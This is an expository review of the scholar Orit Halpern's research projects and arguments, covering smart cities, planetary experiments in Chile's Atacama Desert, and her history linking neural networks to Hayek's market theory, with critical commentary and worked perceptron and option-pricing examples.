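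The founders planned nine years in three phases, each with its own theme. The first phase, from 2020 to 2024, was about artificial intelligence as both a cause and a result of social change. The second began in April 2024 and runs to 2027 under the title "Data ↔ Worlds". The arrow means that data and the world they describe shape each other. TU Dresden says the lab takes the word "laboratory" seriously, and cites the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, who argued that a good experimental set-up produces events nobody expected. Halpern's planetary project is about what happens when people apply that idea outside a laboratory.

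### Governing Through Design

Two larger collaborations link Dresden to her Montreal years. One of these, Governing Through Design, ran from 1 March 2020 to 29 February 2024, according to FHNW's *Governing through Design. An interdisciplinary Inquiry* (2020). It also supported the mining research in Quebec. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded it through Sinergia, a scheme for interdisciplinary research. Halpern led it with Claudia Mareis, of the FHNW Academy of Art and Design in Basel, and Kenny Cupers, of the University of Basel. Concordia was the third partner.

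Researchers on the University of Basel's *Sinergia "Governing through design"* project asked, "How does design govern today?" Since the war, governments and companies have asked designers to solve problems caused by economic restructuring, political instability and environmental damage. The researchers used history to find out how this came about and ethnography, the close observation of people in their own settings, to see how it works now.

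Governing through Design lists research on humanitarian emergencies, the colonial side of infrastructure and Cape Town as a test bed for urban experiments. The Cape Town study usefully adds to Halpern's own work, which draws heavily on newly built Songdo, because researchers in an old and very unequal city can ask how a test affects people who already live there. The list also includes the ethics of growing meat from animal cells and a study of sound and the state. The leaders said from the start that design needed a wider definition, but this one is so wide that it is difficult to say which kinds of government do not involve design.

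### Against Catastrophe

Halpern directs Against Catastrophe, which is part of Governing Through Design and has additional money from Quebec's research fund. Its website opened on 14 September 2022. The project consists of short online publications called Dispatches, commissions for artists and designers working in particular places, and a long-term book with an exhibition.

The Dispatches began as a response to Russia's war against Ukraine. They are meant to be quicker than academic articles and slower than the news. The second, on energy, came out in December 2022 and had five contributors. Ingwersen, Halpern's colleague at the Schaufler Kolleg, edited it with Johanna Mehl. TU Dresden's *Energy Dispatch* (2022) explains that the contributors wanted to avoid choosing between utopia and apocalypse.

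Halpern and her colleagues give no fixed definition of catastrophe, because they want to examine how other people define and use the word. They distrust what they call catastrophic thinking, in which disaster seems normal and only new technology seems able to save anyone. After a flood, for example, someone who thinks only of the catastrophe treats it as a single event and asks for better sensors and a higher wall. The project recommends looking for longer-term causes, which might include a decision forty years earlier to drain a marsh and build houses on it.

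This is a good corrective, though even a working definition would make it easier to apply. Against Catastrophe opens with a list that runs from climate change to market crashes and supply-chain disruptions, which comes close to the catch-all use of "crisis" that Halpern had criticised in planners.

Halpern's essay *After Cybernetics*, on the project's website, discusses a virtual city that the virtual-reality group of Zaha Hadid's architecture firm designed for Liberland, a self-declared micronation on disputed land by the Danube. The group promised "evolution" instead of revolution, and Halpern reads this as unusually frank about what smart cities offer. A smart city, she writes, means "participation, but not necessarily representation or power", since residents supply data and opinions to networks they don't control. Halpern and Mitchell's *Rethinking Smartness* badly needed this distinction.

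She also separates learning from adaptation. A machine adapts to existing conditions, whereas education depends on institutions and lets people imagine different conditions. Her example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that segregated schools could not be equal. Black and white children might have learned the same rules from the same textbooks, but segregation itself did harm. The example is good, but Halpern links it to remarks by Norbert Wiener on education, and the words she quotes have nothing to do with segregation. Her remedy, a city that experiments and reflects on politics, is vaguer, because she proposes no council, court or vote through which residents could do so.

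### The planet as a laboratory

"Planetary Experiments" was also a strand of Governing Through Design, and Halpern is now writing a book on the subject. The best guide to its likely shape is *The Planetary Experiment* (2026), an article by Mitchell, Halpern and the media scholar Henning Schmidgen in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. They distinguish three kinds of experiment, each of which continues today:

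| Kind | Began in | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying | 1830s | The "Magnetic Crusade", for which the British Empire used observatories around the world to measure the Earth's magnetic field |
| Cybernetic control | 1930s | Nuclear tests, and the Rockefeller Foundation's part in the "Green Revolution" in farming |
| Generative management | 1990s | "Digital twins" of the Earth, such as the European Union's Destination Earth |

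A digital twin is a computer model kept up to date with new measurements. Before construction begins, an official could raise a sea wall in the model and see which districts stay dry.

The article argues that it is probably not very helpful to think of global environmental change as an accidental experiment. This is sensible, because people did not burn coal to find out what it would do to the climate, and the word "experiment" makes damage sound like research. But Halpern (2026), in *A Government of Agents*, does not keep to this view. She approves of the sociologist Bruno Latour's claim that the climate crisis and pandemics are collective experiments involving everyone, and she treats economists' "natural experiments" as planetary ones. Yet natural experiments usually depend on a comparison, which is not possible for the whole planet because there is only one Earth. In their study of the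 minimum wage, for example, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised it in 1992, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which did not.

### A case from the Atacama

Halpern's most detailed published case study is of the Atacama Desert in Chile, which also appears in *The Smartness Mandate*. In *Planetary Intelligence*, Halpern (2020) connects an observatory, a lithium works and a mathematics institute, and calls the whole landscape a "planetary testbed".

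In March 2017 she visited ALMA, an array of radio telescopes 5,050 metres above sea level. It was part of the Event Horizon Telescope, the network that produced the first image of a black hole. The finest detail such a network can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the distance between its telescopes. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres and a distance of about 10,700 kilometres, that is 25 millionths of an arcsecond, just enough to show a ring about 42 millionths across. ALMA's own antennas are at most 16 kilometres apart, so the finest detail ALMA alone could resolve would be several hundred times coarser, and astronomers needed a network the size of a planet to show the ring.

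The astronomers also had to remove noise from the data without having seen a black hole before. Halpern asks how anyone could know what to look for, and answers that "our machines are helping us decide". She takes this as a case of communicative objectivity. But her example still involved mechanical objectivity, because the astronomers took precautions against Worthington's mistake of drawing what he expected. Four teams made images without seeing one another's results, and the researchers tested their methods on artificial data, including a disc with no hole in it.

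The lithium works lies a few miles from ALMA. The mining company SQM brings brine to the surface and lets the sun dry it in ponds for almost a year, until workers can scrape up the lithium salt. SQM's technical manager told Halpern that the process uses almost no chemicals. But its use of water threatens Indigenous communities as well as flamingos and shrimp. Astrobiologists want the brines left alone because the bacteria in them may give clues to life on Mars. To reduce the harm, the manager promised desalination plants and better ways to capture evaporation.

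Halpern found the link between the two sites at the University of Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling in Santiago. Researchers there hoped to use methods from astronomy to find ore and predict whether a mine would stay stable. One manager wanted to replace the hierarchies of mining with feedback from billions of sensors. Halpern compares this to a clock falling into a black hole. To someone watching from outside, the clock keeps slowing and never quite reaches the edge. Better models similarly let a mine keep going as its ore gets poorer, so the end always seems some way off. But she points out that "Earth is not a black hole", so the ore and the water still run out.

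The comparison explains her worry well, but her main figure does not support it. She credits AI and big data with raising Chile's share of the world's copper from 16 to 30 per cent between the 1990s and about 2020. Most of that rise came in the 1990s, when huge new mines such as Escondida started production, well before machine learning was common in mining. A stronger test would compare a single mine's output and water use before and after it adopted the new methods.

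Halpern acknowledges that her study is not a complete ethnography and that she is not a specialist on Chile. The people she quotes from her visits are mostly scientists, engineers and managers. She discusses the Indigenous communities who may lose their water only in summary, but a book about experiments on the planet will need to include accounts from the people living where they take place.

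## Her history of neural networks and markets, and her public views on AI, 2021 to 2026

Halpern is writing a history of automation, intelligence and freedom in Dresden, and so far it is mostly a history of neural networks. In TU Dresden's *Speculative History of AI*, she organizes the project around liberty, equality and fraternity, the motto of both France and Haiti. Liberty covers how economists and brain scientists changed the idea of freedom, equality covers weights and statistics, and fraternity covers how older theories of human groups shaped social networks. She treats AI as an epistemology, as she and Mitchell treated smartness. She wants to ask which kinds of humans and machines people desire, and who desires them, rather than whether machines will replace people.

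Most of her published work concerns liberty. The central article, "The Future will not be Calculated" (2022), appeared in "Surplus Data", a special issue of *Critical Inquiry* that Halpern edited with Patrick Jagoda, Jeffrey West Kirkwood and Leif Weatherby. In September 2021, she and the media researcher Johannes Bruder had published "Optimal Brain Damage" in *Culture Machine*. It shares its title with a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun and two colleagues, who shrank a neural network by deleting its least important connections.

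### Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt

The 2022 article starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek, a founder of neoliberalism. In 1947 he brought together the Mont Pelerin Society, whose members wanted an alternative to socialist planning and to John Maynard Keynes's view that governments should steer demand. Neoliberals want a state that sets up and protects markets, unlike people who simply want the state to do less.

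In a 1945 essay, Hayek argued that no planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". In his example, when a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a canning factory abroad uses less of it without hearing about the mine. Halpern (2025) retells this history in the book chapter *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence* and calls the result "environmental intelligence", in which the market seems to hold more knowledge than anyone in it.

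The psychologist Donald Hebb described the brain in a similar way in 1949. He proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Halpern's example is a baby who sees many cats. The same group of cells fires each time, though no single cell holds a picture of a cat, and the more often the group fires, the more readily it responds to the next cat.

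Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, turned this kind of theory into a machine. A neural network is a computing system of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of its connections, called weights. Rosenblatt's perceptron, described in 1958, was one of the first. He used probability theory instead of symbolic logic because he wanted to know how a brain with partly random wiring could learn from many examples.

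### A perceptron with three photocells

Rosenblatt's best-known machine had 400 photocells, but three are enough to show how it learned. Suppose pattern A lights cells 1 and 2, pattern B lights cells 2 and 3, and the machine should fire only for A. Each cell has a weight, which starts at zero. The machine adds up the weights of the lit cells and fires if the total is above zero. If it fails to fire when it should, the trainer's rule adds 1 to the weight of each lit cell, and if it fires when it shouldn't, the rule subtracts 1 from each.

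| Step | Pattern | Total | Response | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Silent (wrong) | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | Fires (wrong) | 1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | Fires (right) | 1, 0, −1 |
| 4 | B | −1 | Silent (right) | 1, 0, −1 |

Cell 2 lights up for both patterns, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and its weight ended at zero without anyone setting it there. This is what learning without a planner means. With 400 cells and many patterns, nobody could easily have worked out the weights by hand.

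But somebody chose the patterns and decided which one should make the machine fire. Halpern writes that engineers correct such networks by comparing the result with "the original input", but they actually compare it with the answer they wanted. A market can't be corrected this way, because nobody can tell the canning factory the correct amount of tin.

### Freedom without government

Halpern argues that for all three men, networks could learn and evolve in ways that no single neuron or person could, so minds, machines and economies could adapt "without government". She thinks this changed the meaning of freedom. In the older democratic ideal, free citizens reason about public questions and help decide them. For Hayek, freedom meant not being coerced, and in Halpern's reading this became the freedom to join the market.

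Her main political example is affirmative action. If a labour market is a natural learning process, a law that makes employers recruit more Black workers looks like meddling by people with less information than the market processes. Past discrimination then becomes irrelevant, since the market's present result already counts as intelligent.

Halpern presents Hayek as more extreme than he was. She says he thought human beings "incapable of reason", but in the passage she quotes, he credits individuals with knowledge that nobody else has, including which of their own aims matter most. He also accepted that the state should guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing, so "without government" describes a popular version of Hayek more accurately than it describes his own views. Halpern concedes that his idea of freedom could have supported laws giving everyone access to the market,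 and says that the governments of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher did not take it that way.

The chapter doesn't provide enough evidence for the step to civil rights. Halpern's strongest sentence there, that efforts against structural injustice come to look like "a conspiracy against emergence, economy, and intelligence", cites an unpublished master's thesis about money. A better example would be the economist Thomas Sowell, who based *Knowledge and Decisions* (1980) on Hayek's 1945 essay and was a prominent opponent of affirmative action. His work would support the connection between Hayek and civil rights, but not the one with neural networks.

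### Options, noise and an empty trading floor

*Financializing Intelligence* (Halpern, 2023), an essay for e-flux's architecture platform, extends the argument to finance. In the mid-twentieth century, clerks at the New York Stock Exchange could not keep up with trading and sometimes failed to enter prices. The exchange introduced computerised desks in the 1960s, and officials hoped that a market run by algorithms would need no regulator, since computers follow their rules. The case is useful because the officials themselves linked automation with less government.

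Halpern gives more space to Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 model, and repeats the claim from *The Smartness Mandate* that it prices options by volatility rather than the company's real worth. The earlier example of a 100-dollar share that will be worth 90 or 110 next month shows what is right about this claim. Someone who buys half a share and sells one option to buy a share at 100 will have 45 dollars either way: half of 90, or half of 110 minus the 10 dollars owed on the option. Ignoring interest, a guaranteed 45 dollars should cost 45 today. Half a share costs 50, so the option must sell for 5, however likely the share is to rise.

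Halpern misreads the opening of Black and Scholes's article. They wrote that if the market prices options correctly, nobody should be able to make "sure profits" by combining bets for and against a share. Halpern reasons that because people do make money, the prices must be wrong and mispricing must be essential to markets. Black and Scholes assumed the opposite. If the option sold for 7 dollars, a trader could spend 43 dollars and be certain to collect 45, and others would copy the trade until the option's price fell to 5. This argument rules out only sure profits, so it is consistent with people making money by taking risks.

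Her reading of Black's 1986 essay "Noise" has a similar problem. Black argued that markets need people who trade on worthless information, because two well-informed traders would seldom want opposite sides of the same deal. For Halpern, this makes noise "the very infrastructure for value". Yet Black also suggested that a market is efficient if prices stay between half and twice the true value, which is a very loose standard but still assumes there is a true value.

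Halpern's claim that models "make markets" has much better support. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose book she cites, found that option prices in Chicago moved closer to the Black-Scholes formula after 1973, partly because traders carried printed sheets of prices calculated with it. After the 1987 crash, prices moved away from the formula again.

The 2025 chapter also describes how, in 1997, the company that ran the exchange's technology asked Asymptote, a young architecture firm, to design a three-dimensional virtual trading floor. Traders were already moving to screens, and Halpern wonders why anyone wanted a digital copy of a room that was becoming unnecessary. In the mock-ups, numbers move around the trading posts but there are no people. She reads them as showing a market that makes its own decisions and turns its users into data. The architects encouraged such readings by comparing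 the exchange to Hieronymus Bosch's *The Garden of Earthly Delights*.

Halpern assumes the model's users would be traders. If it was instead meant for operations staff watching for faults and unusual trading, as the project is usually described, they had little reason to want it to show people. Asymptote also wanted users to be able to see the entire floor, which is an odd aim for a Hayekian design, since Hayek argued that nobody can survey the whole market.

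Halpern ends the chapter with the 2008 crash. Financial contracts had tied poor and middle-class homeowners to one another's debts, and she asks whether people could use that connection politically. She mentions Occupy and the Chilean protests of 2019 as attempts, but doesn't say how shared debt would help such a movement win anything.

### The 2026 article

*The Ideology of the Neural Network*, published in the journal *Human Computation* in March 2026, covers the same decades and the same mixture of economics, psychology and machine learning, but puts more weight on the neural network's role in carrying ideas about human biology into technology and economics. This helps explain the appeal of comparing markets to brains. If brains organise themselves, a market that resembles a brain can seem natural, and regulating it can seem as odd as regulating neurons.

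The article also connects this history to the alt-right, and Halpern hopes that knowing it will help people imagine "more diverse and equitable AI". The alt-right is a difficult case for her argument because many of its supporters dislike free trade and want a forceful state at the border. The historian Quinn Slobodian provides some of the kind of evidence she needs in *Hayek's Bastards* (2025), where he traces parts of the far right to people who came out of neoliberal circles by following their writings and organisations.

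### Who had read whom

The strongest link between neural networks and markets in Halpern's history is a citation in Rosenblatt's 1958 article, where he credited both Hebb and Hayek with ideas behind his approach. Halpern documents this by page. Rosenblatt was citing *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek's book on how the nervous system sorts sensations, so he did not necessarily take anything from Hayek's economics.

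The link from Hebb to Hayek is weaker. Halpern says that Hayek inherited his idea of environmental intelligence "directly" from Hebb, but she finds that idea in an essay from 1945, four years before Hebb's book. Hayek had drafted his theory of the senses as a student around 1920. He wrote in the preface to *The Sensory Order* that he came across Hebb's book only when his own was nearly finished, and then wondered whether to publish. The two men reached similar ideas separately. This does not seriously weaken the 2022 article, which calls all three thinkers "symptoms" of a wider change.

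Halpern also places Rosenblatt at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and says that he alone concentrated on the neuron while the others worked on symbols and language. The usual lists of participants do not include him. The workshop's proposal listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and Nathaniel Rochester, one of the organisers, was already testing Hebb's theory on an IBM computer. The founders of AI were therefore interested in neural networks before Rosenblatt published, and Hayek's influence isn't needed to explain that interest.

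Black's connection to AI was to symbolic AI, not to the neural networks that Halpern's argument concerns. Halpern calls him a student of Marvin Minsky. Black's doctoral thesis was about a program that answered questions by logical deduction, and Minsky later wrote, with Seymour Papert, the best-known critique of perceptrons, an early type of neural network.

The US Office of Naval Research, a government agency with long-term plans, funded Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, which Halpern treats as a model of order without government. The Navy presented the machine to the press in 1958. This funding counts against any suggestion that market incentives produced the perceptron. It doesn't refute Halpern, because a state can pay for research on decentralised systems, and Rosenblatt's ideas did not have to match his sponsor's.

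The timing is a bigger problem. Halpern's project page dates the merging of these ideas to the 1970s, when neoliberal economics was gaining influence and the options formula was spreading, but neural networks were out of favour at the time. In the 1980s, under Reagan and Thatcher, companies mostly bought "expert systems", programs in which engineers wrote down a specialist's rules. If neural networks and free markets supported each other as closely as Halpern thinks, neural networks should have been the more popular technology in that decade, the most successful one for free-market politics.

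### What an origin can tell us

Even a well-documented origin might reveal little about AI today. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, developed statistical regression while studying heredity, but a hospital that uses regression to choose a drug dose is not practising eugenics. To show that history matters, a historian has to find an original assumption that still affects what a system does.

The evidence is mixed on whether present neural networks resemble markets. Halpern writes that a perceptron can draw on the judgments of large populations, which describes a language model much better than it describes Rosenblatt's photocells. Such a model learns from text by millions of people, few of whom agreed to take part and none of whom decide how the company uses it. But engineers train the whole network to reduce a single measure of error, and then train it further towards behaviour the company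 has chosen, which is closer to central planning than to a market.

Halpern could accept this, since she also writes that all computer systems are "programmed, and therefore planned". On that view, self-organization is a misleading story about AI, and the teacher in the three-photocell example supports her. But elsewhere she claims that AI technologies really do rest on ideas of self-organization. She needs to say which she means, because reformers should look for the people doing the planning if the story is false, and change the technology if it is true.

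Halpern thinks neural networks helped to displace the reasoning individual of liberal philosophy. In *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, Halpin (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that AI is an attempt to automate that individual, whom he traces to Locke and Kant, and that work on neural networks still located intelligence in the individual. He has a good case, because the units in a network, unlike buyers and sellers in a market, have no aims of their own, and together they produce one answer, as one person would. But Halpern's account better explains why the answer can seem to come from nobody in particular.

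Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) also discusses Hayek, but traces AI mainly to the way employers divided and measured labour. McQuillan (2019) starts from how machine learning operates and examines how this combines with political conditions to produce authoritarian tendencies. McQuillan's approach is a more direct way to criticise a present system because it doesn't depend on who had read whose work in 1958.

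### Halpern on AI in public

Halpern's public statements are less gloomy than her articles. In a 2023 interview for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, *Our computer systems mirror our economic ideas about markets*, she rejected both nostalgia and "technophobia". She said that "the future of AI is not already known" and that researchers should help people imagine several versions of it. She also wants researchers to prepare alternative policies before a crisis or social change creates an opening, instead of only reacting to right-wing groups.

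When asked for alternatives, Halpern said there was no one answer, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was "pretty much advocating fascist or totalitarian solutions". This is unfair to someone who merely has a firm view on whether, for example, employers should be allowed to reject applicants by algorithm. It also makes her position hard to use, since a legislature eventually has to pass one law. Her account of where politics happens is more helpful. She argued that as rights turn into access to markets and social networks, struggles for power move there too, as misinformation and battles over attention.

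In 2025 she returned to Dartmouth as part of a series of fellows working on language, free expression and technology. In her lecture on 14 May, *AI, Neo-Liberal Economics and Reactionary Politics*, she presented the history to a general audience and asked what it means for present politics. A month later she was a guest on the New Models podcast. In their introduction to the episode, *Orit Halpern on Agentic Imaginaries* (2025), the hosts summarised her view as that AI technologies are "neither inevitable nor inhuman", which is consistent with what she told the Weizenbaum Institute.

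Jordi Pérez Colomé interviewed her for *El País* about *The Smartness Mandate*. In the headline, she asks why everything now has to be "smart" and why people want it to be. *Where we have been, are, and will be* (Iapaolo, 2025) is an interview with her and Mitchell on smartness and intelligence. The Argentine newspaper *Clarín* featured her on the alt-right, AI and the future of education, according to TU Dresden's *Orit Halpern featured in Clarín journal in Argentina*. In March 2026 she was due to join a panel at a Bonn conference on AI in research (TU Dresden, *Roundtable Talk by Prof. Orit Halpern at University of Bonn*, 2026). Halpern has made no known public statement on extinction risk, superintelligence or AI alignment.
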